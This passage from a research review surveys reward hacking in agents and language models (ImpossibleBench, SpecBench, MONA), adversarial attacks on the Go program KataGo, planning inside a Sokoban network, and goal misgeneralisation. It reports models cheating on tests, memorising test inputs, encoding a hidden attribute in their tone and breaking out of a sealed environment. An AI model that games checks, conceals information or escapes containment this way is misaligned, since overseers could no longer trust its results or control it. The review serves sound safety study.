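A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also poorly predicted how well it withstood optimisation. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories, yet they produced writers with lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold judge has weaknesses too. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories written when its ratings peaked began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare some of the best writers, but the results were inconclusive.

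### Shortening the horizon

Researchers can also limit exploitation by leaving the flawed reward unchanged and changing which plans training can reinforce. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) did this in *MONA* by shortening the agent's optimisation horizon, which is the number of future steps whose rewards count towards the value of an action during training.

Their simplest task takes place on a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns one point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for every step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box, which keeps the episode going while it gets both boxes into the hole. An honest plan that took 10 steps would earn 0.90 points, and a dishonest plan that took 30 would earn 1.70.

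The first steps of the dishonest plan earn no immediate reward, so an agent optimised only for its next reward has no incentive to take them. But it also has no incentive to take useful first steps, such as walking towards a box. The method therefore adds a second reward, for which an overseer scores each action by how useful it seems for the future, without seeing how the plan turns out.

The agent with a one-step horizon pushed a single box into the hole when the overseer's scores were accurate. With a long enough horizon, the agent blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the scores, agents with very short horizons often failed at the task. But even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon let the agent do the task well without cheating.

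The experiment restricts which plans are rewarded during training, but the agent can still block the camera in every version. The result supports the claim that an agent won't learn a dishonest plan of several steps if training gives the early steps no credit for the later reward. An agent that already had the plan from another source could still carry it out, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee against this.

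They also tried the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one task, the model assessed loan applications by first rewriting each one without the applicant's nationality, then deciding from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and an English teacher's identical finances with warnings about how little she had left over. When the model was trained with the short horizon, changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

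In another task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests and bad programs that passed them. Training with the short horizon led to a lower measured reward but better programs, as judged by tests the model had not written.

Whether the method reduces performance depends on the objective being measured. In the programming task, it lowered proxy reward but raised true performance. In the loan task, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality. It would reduce true performance when the overseer can't recognise a good plan. The researchers give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with their method would probably not learn to play it. They don't recommend the method for current systems, for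 which they think better monitoring is enough.

The method also depends on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's scores. When the researchers calculated the scores by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the hidden nationality reappeared. The method does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

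### Cheating rates of language-model agents

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often programming agents cheat when they cannot succeed honestly. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. They instructed agents to follow the description and stop if they found a faulty test, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

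GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version based on real software projects, and 2.9 per cent in a version based on short self-contained problems with the same kind of alteration. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the test conditions. On another set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with loose instructions and 1 per cent with strict ones. On the software projects, letting models hand a faulty task back to a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised both the average pass rate on the ordinary tasks, from 80 to 83 per cent, and the average cheating rate on the impossible ones, from 33 to 38 per cent.

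#### Reasoning

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. They used eight settings, five of which did not involve programming. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploitation in all four pairs of models, by 32 to 170 per cent, partly because some models could not get far enough in the harder tasks before this training to have a chance to cheat.

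How much a model reasoned during testing had a weaker effect. All six models tested cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating, and two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as at high effort. So longer reasoning may help a model find an exploit, but it may also give the model a chance to reject it.

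#### Difficulty

The evidence on difficulty is more consistent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games with planted ways to cheat. Making the puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, raised the cheating rate for most models and games.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked at how models reached their answers to science questions. Models used a shortcut instead of working out the answer in 2.2 per cent of cases on easy questions, 28.3 per cent on competition problems and 37.4 per cent on questions at the frontier of knowledge. A different set of models answered the easy questions, so difficulty may not explain all of the increase from easy questions to competition problems.

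*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on large programming projects, from a simple data reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the project description required. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the researchers measured a model's reward hacking as the gap between its pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

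In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between a program's pass rates on visible and hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size. The worst gap was 21 points for projects under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points for those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent produced 2,900 lines of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler. Letting agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and often widened it in the worst runs.

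#### More capable models that hack less

In this experiment, stronger models had smaller gaps. A gap can come from gaming the tests, but a weak programmer who builds each feature honestly and can't make the features work together will also have one. The result shows that test scores overstate the ability of weak models more than that of strong ones, but it doesn't show that strong models are more honest.

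*Right Answer, Wrong Method* found a similar pattern by examining how models reached their answers. On hard questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used shortcuts for 8.2 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 44.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, a much weaker model. However, newer agents cheated more on CheatBench's matched tasks.

These results are compatible if capability has two effects. A more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat, but it also needs to cheat less often because it can do more tasks without cheating. The balance between these effects would then depend on how hard the task is for that model, so a newer model might look honest until it is tested on harder tasks.

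*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives some support for this. The benchmark's tasks have honest solutions as well as shortcuts, and 13 models used the shortcuts at rates from zero (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9 per cent (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks used shortcuts more often on harder variants.

Capability is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek-V3 had the same initial training as R1-Zero but used shortcuts only 0.6 per cent of the time. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on examples. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it fits the results from Nishimura-Gasparian's four pairs.

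### Were these environments built to be exploited?

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the loopholes, wrote the flawed rewards or made honest success impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the evidence on reward hacking and found it consistent but weak. It concluded that models clearly can behave this way, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would under natural conditions.

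This objection is convincing when applied to the rates themselves. GPT-5's 76 per cent comes from a setting in which nobody could pass honestly, and the highest rate on Thaman's tasks, where honest solutions exist, was 13.9 per cent. Neither figure measures how often an agent cheats in ordinary work. Comparisons between models within one environment are more robust because every model faces the same loopholes, but the models' ranking can change from one environment to the next.

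The objection is weaker as an argument that the behaviour is an artefact. Flawed rewards did not always lead to exploitation, since four of the nine that Pan and colleagues tested did no damage as networks grew. Some of the planted loopholes also resemble real ones. Thaman points out that a widely used programming benchmark leaves its test files where agents can reach them. Simple precautions on Thaman's own tasks removed 88 per cent of the exploitation without making agents less successful, which suggests that much of it depends on easily avoided carelessness.

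Exploitation also occurs when researchers have not planted an opportunity for it. Most of the 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected come from research with some other purpose, and they mostly left out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that its designers had tried to seal. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested recent programming models in an environment from which the answers had been removed, and found that nearly all of them searched for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks.

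## Do the skills of narrow agents carry over to new situations?

A narrow agent can exploit a flaw or carry out a complicated plan only in situations where its skills still work. If its skills fail in unfamiliar surroundings, it may still cause accidents there.

To find out, researchers train an agent on one set of levels or positions, test it on others, and report the difference between the two scores, called the generalisation gap. A small gap can also mean that the agent learned little. An agent that scores 2 out of 10 on both sets has no gap, but it does worse on new levels than an agent that scores 9 on its training levels and 6 on new ones, a gap of 3.

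### New levels of the same game

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. Levels differ in layout, appearance and starting positions. All the games use the same 15 actions, so a new level changes what the agent sees and what it should do, but not which actions it can take.

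Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 game levels, then tested them on new ones. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on unfamiliar ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close this gap. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so the improvement came from the variety of levels rather than from more training.

A high training score can be misleading. In another experiment, the agent always met the levels in the same order and went back to the first one whenever it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

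Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels. Larger networks also did more damage with some of Pan and colleagues' flawed rewards. The same increase in capability can therefore make an agent more adaptable and, if its reward is wrong, more harmful.

Later work supports the finding about variety. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 training levels are enough to close the gap in MiniGrid, a simpler set of tasks, but that Procgen needs more than 10,000. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes significant gaps in all 16 Procgen games when agents train on the usual 200 or 500 levels, even with leading training methods.

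Procgen is a fairly easy test, because the same generator produces the training and test levels, and nobody selects test levels to make the agent fail. It also measures only an agent's score. To find out what the agent is pursuing, researchers need a different test, such as moving the coin in CoinRun, one of the 16 games.

### A superhuman program that amateurs' victims can beat

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, a very strong public Go program, learns much as AlphaZero did, by playing against itself and using tree search to choose its moves.

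In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat the Go program KataGo. These attackers could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, an attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker first played weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning.

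The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Training against the patched KataGo produced a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. This estimate often drops only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo.

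The attackers are bad at Go, and amateurs beat them easily. But the attackers beat KataGo, and KataGo beats human players, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An idealised form of self-play would end with a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training did not produce one.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

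### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's developer, David Wu, thinks the cause is a shortage of examples. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the attacks, he writes that self-play explores the usual kinds of fight reasonably well but rarely produces rings. Rings also come in a huge number of varieties, differing in size, the space inside them and the condition of the groups around them. What KataGo learns about other fights does not carry over well enough to cover them all.

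Wu also suggested a mechanism, in a comment under *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning each layer applies the same calculation at every point of the board, using information from nearby points. Such a network could judge whether a group is safe by passing counts of the adjacent empty points from stone to stone. This would work in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so training would do little to produce a more complicated method. If the stones formed a ring, the counts could keep travelling round it and come out wrong.

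*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether convolution caused the weakness. The team trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A version of the ring attacker adapted to the new program still beat it in 78 per cent of games. This rules out convolution as the sole cause, but fits Wu's point about missing examples, since the new program had also learned only from its own games. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because a program has little incentive to explore when its opponent plays and reasons exactly as it does.

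### What more search did

The table shows how often the ring attacker beat KataGo without the passing rule. A "visit" is one simulation in KataGo's tree search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the fall from 97 per cent is too large for that. Searching about 2,400 times as much therefore helped, but KataGo still lost most of its games to a player that amateurs can beat.

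A search of this kind relies on the network to evaluate the positions where its simulations stop. Suppose the network gives KataGo a 99 per cent chance of winning in every position before the ring is captured. If 95 simulations in 100 stop before the capture, and the five that reach it count as losses, the average is still 94 per cent. Once the search finds a forced capture, it will concentrate on that line and the estimate will fall, but by then it may be too late to save the ring.

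Using more compute on the same moves does not by itself correct a wrong evaluation. It helps when the search reaches the point where the stones are captured, because the result then no longer depends on the network's evaluation. An exhaustive search would not need the network at all, but nobody can run one for Go.

### Three attempted defences

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. At first, 0.08 per cent of its practice games started from such positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. This worked well against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the same version, even when that version used 4,096 visits.

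Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other was the program with a vision transformer. The table shows how successful newly trained attackers were, including one figure from *Beyond the Board*.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
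|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
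| Same program | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks still used rings, but the rings differed in details such as their size and the stones inside them, which hardly matter to a human defender. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo learned to beat each attacker it trained against, usually more than 95 per cent of the time, but this did not protect it from the next attacker.

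The defences did have some effect. The separately trained attacker was very effective when the defender searched with 512 visits but nearly harmless at 4,096, so training against attacks and searching more can work well together. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. They think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. However, finding the attacks is difficult, and took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

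Methods that find weaknesses with less compute would therefore help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations that an agent handles badly and doesn't need to train an opponent first. Training to fix KataGo's blind spots was still going on in 2025, according to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained versions.

KataGo can really play Go, even though it mishandles these positions. They almost never arise unless somebody sets out to create them, and any program that plays imperfectly has some weakness. But a system's average strength is a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent who looks for its worst case, even when that opponent can make only legal moves.

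### An agent that uses extra time well

Extra compute works better in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on generated levels of 10 by 10 squares with four boxes. The agents had no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Their network was recurrent, meaning it kept an internal state from one step to the next. The best version passed this state through the same three layers three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of new levels from the same source. A rival design that explicitly simulated future moves solved 84 per cent.

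Guez and colleagues argued that a planner should handle new layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute, and their agent did all three. They tested the effect of extra time by making the agent wait at the start of a level while its network kept computing.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the same kind of agent and studied why waiting helps. Waiting for six extra steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 per cent, but the rate declined slightly after 16. Waiting helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent could solve only after waiting, it tended to push the first box on to a target about four steps too early if it did not wait, which could block the other boxes.

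The agent had also found a way to get more computing time. Near the start of some levels, it walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. When the researchers made it wait six steps first, about three quarters of these early circles disappeared. When they made it stand still instead of circling, it usually went on to follow the same path as it had after circling. The circling was therefore mostly a way to keep computing, and training had rewarded it because mistakes lost the agent more reward than the extra steps did.

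### Plans inside the Sokoban network

An agent without a plan might still benefit from waiting, so researchers have looked for plans inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step there and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would leave the square and which way. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network must have computed much of this information itself.

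Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate the longer the network computed. They seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a blocked route.

To check that the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built 200 levels where the agent could reach the boxes by a short path, which it normally took, or a long one. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the long path as the route to follow and the short path as one the agent would never take. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level in 98.8 per cent of trials, compared with 27.8 per cent for random changes of similar size. In a similar test with routes for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

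Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. But they distinguish having a plan from searching for one, and define search as producing several plans, estimating how well each would turn out and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network assigns values to alternative plans, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this sense.

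A later study explains how the network can revise a plan without comparing complete alternatives. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that parts of the network's state, which they call path channels, each stand for movement in a particular direction. High activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move that way from there. The process works roughly like this:

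1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Its connections extend each path by a square at a time, going straight on where possible and turning where necessary.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases its last few steps.
4. Where two paths conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

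When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing what the other channels had stored lowered it by 10.5 per cent. There were more path channels than other channels, but erasing the same number of path channels as other channels still lowered success by 41.3 per cent.

### Does training favour internal search?

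These results bear on a dispute over whether training favours networks that search internally. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that it may, because a search procedure with a simple objective is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. The network can store a method for finding a good response to each situation instead of storing all the responses.

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov objected that compactness is the wrong thing to measure. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and amount of computation are already fixed. A short search program may need far more computation than the network can do, and any computation used to compare candidates is unavailable for better rules of thumb. Vendrov made an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes,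 where there may be no good rules of thumb to learn.

John Wentworth (2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search* that efficient search doesn't have to produce and test whole plans. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops looks first for a free hour and then for a shop near wherever they will be. Each constraint rules out many plans at once, so the search needs much less computation than Vendrov's objection suggests. Vendrov agreed that this was a strong argument and said he now considered internal search substantially more likely, though he still rejected the argument from compactness. He thought that problems made up of similar smaller problems would favour internal search even more, but only in recurrent networks.

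The Sokoban network shows that ordinary training can produce internal planning. It does little to settle the debate about training in general, because Vendrov already expected search in recurrent networks trained on randomly generated levels, as this one was. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrence, which is harder to fit with his view, but that network played Sokoban too.

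Whether the network "searches" also depends on the definition. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best. The network extends and erases pieces of routes, which is closer to Wentworth's idea of search. But Wentworth meant a general method that accepts many kinds of problem, and this network accepts only Sokoban levels. It could plan very well in Sokoban and still be unable to plan anything outside the game.

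### Larger boards

The Sokoban agent's skill carries over only partly to larger levels. The final part of the network, which chooses the move, works only on boards of the training size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move from the network's internal state. They left the rest of the network unchanged and tested the agent on existing collections of levels.

| Size compared with training | Levels solved | Share |
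|---|---|---|
| No larger | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The score was low even on levels of familiar size, so size was not the only difficulty. These levels came from different sources than the training levels, and the replacement did not always pick the same move as the original. Still, it solved some levels with three to four times the area of a training level.

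Simple zigzag corridors are a cleaner test of path length. The agent solved all of them up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it waited. Waiting does not help if the network cannot hold a path of the required length. In the later study, the researchers multiplied the strength of the connections that extend paths by 1.4. This kept longer paths stable, and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level. The planning method carried over to the larger level, but someone who understood the network had to adjust it.

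Go programs have a similar limit. KataGo trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, and a post in *Large board go (21x21 and up)* reports that the same networks seemed to work reasonably well on boards of up to 29 by 29. A convolutional network can process a board of any size because it applies the same local calculations everywhere, but this doesn't guarantee good moves. According to the KataGo project, the official networks start to play nonsensically on boards with sides longer than 30 points. A version that somebody trained for months on large boards beats them almost every time at those sizes.

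### New rules and training across many games

A change of rules can be harder for an agent than a change of board size, even when the agent receives the rules as an input. The "gift" attack on KataGo depends on superko, a rule against repeating any earlier whole-board position. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but superko forbids it. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids.

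Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the version of superko. He points out that the version makes no difference in more than 99.9 per cent of positions. Similar shapes come up in ordinary games, where the gift is usually harmless. The network had therefore trained with the rule many times, but the rule had almost never mattered. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, which Wu thinks is why more search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

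Developers can prepare an agent for new rules by varying the rules during training in ways that often affect how it should act. DeepMind did this in 2021 with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the terrain, objects and players' goals. After training on a vast number of these games, agents earned at least some reward in every test level that a person could solve. The tests included forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that the agents had not trained on.

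DeepMind's next agent, AdA (2023), played games with hidden rules, such as which objects turn into something else when they touch, and had several tries at each. It used its memory of earlier tries to work out the rules and improved about as quickly as human players, without any change to its parameters. In 2025 DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, which can follow instructions in video games it has not trained on. But it is built on the language model Gemini, so some of its adaptability may come from training on text and images rather than from playing games.

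These agents are no longer narrow in the tasks they train on, although they still act only inside games. XLand's new games come from the same generator as its old ones, as Procgen's levels do, so success there does not show that an agent could handle rules of a completely different kind or an opponent trained to beat it. Some researchers vary the opponents as well. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses environments and opponents together during training.

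On this evidence, narrow agents cope best with new layouts, if they have trained on thousands of different ones. They cope with moderately larger boards if their method of playing works at any size, but extra time to think does not remove the limit on board size. They can handle new rules if training has made them pay attention to rules. Otherwise, they may ignore even a familiar rule. Opponents who search for weaknesses are the hardest to withstand, because they can keep steering the game towards situations the training left out.

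## Do the goals of narrow agents carry over to new situations?

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not want. In a hypothetical example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent trained in mazes with red doors navigates just as skilfully to other red objects when the doors are blue. Koch, Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in trained agents in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They called it an objective robustness failure, and in a later version of the paper adopted the present name, which Rohin Shah had proposed.

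An agent that loses its skills in a new situation may get stuck or crash, and the harm it causes is limited to accidents. An agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes than one that does nothing, and the more capable it is, the worse those outcomes can be.

Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on a flawed reward. An agent whose goal misgeneralises scores badly on the reward once the situation changes, even if the reward is correct.

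| Failure | Does the agent act competently? | Does it score well on its reward? | Is the reward at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | No | No | Not necessarily |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Reward hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an agent can also learn a reward incorrectly when the reward itself was already flawed.

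Extra capability can help an agent that loses its skills in new situations, but it can also make the effects of a wrong goal worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans using a model of what its actions lead to. With a better model, the agent makes fewer mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but if it is wrong about which outcomes are worth reaching, it also reaches the wrong ones more reliably.

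### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Koch and colleagues used modified versions of Procgen games. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach its only reward, a coin at the far right. They trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels, enough variety for skills to carry over to new levels in most Procgen games. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

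The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It picked up the coin only when it happened to bump into it.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. Even 2 per cent removed most of the failures, and higher shares reduced them further. But agents trained this way died or got stuck more often, perhaps because finding a coin is harder than running to the right.

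In a maze game, researchers trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another version, the reward was a yellow gem in a random place, so the agent could not rely on position. When tested with a yellow star and a red gem, the agent almost always went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. That is a mistake if the designers wanted it to collect gems, but nothing in the training distinguished that goal from collecting yellow objects.

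In the third game, the agent earns a reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displays the keys it already had.

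A success rate alone can hide this kind of failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and found that it collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with moved coins. But a script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

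Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, also tested a remedy. Their algorithm collects images from 50 of the new levels, without any rewards, and constructs two candidate goals that both fit the training. A person looks at a picture typical of each goal and picks the right one. After further training towards the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.70 per cent of the coins. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, collected 65.42 per cent. So one answer from a person can help, at least when there are only two candidates and a picture shows the difference. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

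### Why training cannot separate goals that coincide

Suppose the coin is at the end of every training level, so that touching it and reaching the end always happen together. If an agent is trained twice from the same random starting point, once with a reward for touching the coin and once for reaching the end, every reward arrives at the same moment in both runs. Every adjustment to the network is therefore the same, and the resulting agents are identical. More training on such levels, or a larger network, would not reveal which reward the designers had in mind.

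What the agent does when the coin moves depends on the inductive biases of its network and training method, which make some behaviours easier to learn than others. Koch and colleagues expect agents to favour a stand-in that is simpler, easier to predict or more often available than the true reward. "Move right" is a very simple rule for choosing actions, and in the third game keys come up more often than opened chests. Koch and colleagues add that a larger network may help if the true reward is hard to predict.

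Goals that only nearly coincide can cause the same problem. In the game with keys and chests, keys never earned a reward by themselves, so there was evidence throughout training against collecting them for their own sake. But an agent that overvalued keys lost very little reward while keys were scarce.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes similar failures in other kinds of system. In a small grid game, an agent earns points for collecting apples and loses points when monsters catch it. It can also pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. One agent was trained in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples than an agent trained in long games. Training in games of 100 steps fixed this, because those games included stretches without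 monsters.

An agent can also cause the shift by getting better at its task. Another of their agents earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While it was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it was good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole area and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees.

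Researchers had designed those games to show the problem, but one of Shah and colleagues' examples came from an existing agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and during training a second player showed it the correct order. When the researchers replaced this guide with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it from sphere to sphere and kept losing points, although it could observe its own score. It would have scored about zero by standing still, so its skill made the result worse. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent lost its skill and got stuck.

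The failure does not require reinforcement learning either. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Every example had included questions, so the examples fitted a rule of always asking first as well as they fitted a rule of asking only when necessary.

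### Inside the cheese-seeking network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the inner workings of one of the maze agents. During its training, the cheese could be anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. The agent was then tested in about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the top right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so it had learned something about cheese as well as about the corner.

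A formula using three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, correctly predicted the agent's choices 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path. They concluded that the network has several goals and that features of the maze affect which one it pursues.

About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. To test what these 11 channels do, the team replaced their contents with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

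Changing one number out of 32,768 often sent the agent to a place the researchers had chosen. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right corner, and moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit. The network must therefore also track the cheese in ways the team did not find.

### Is "goal" the right word?

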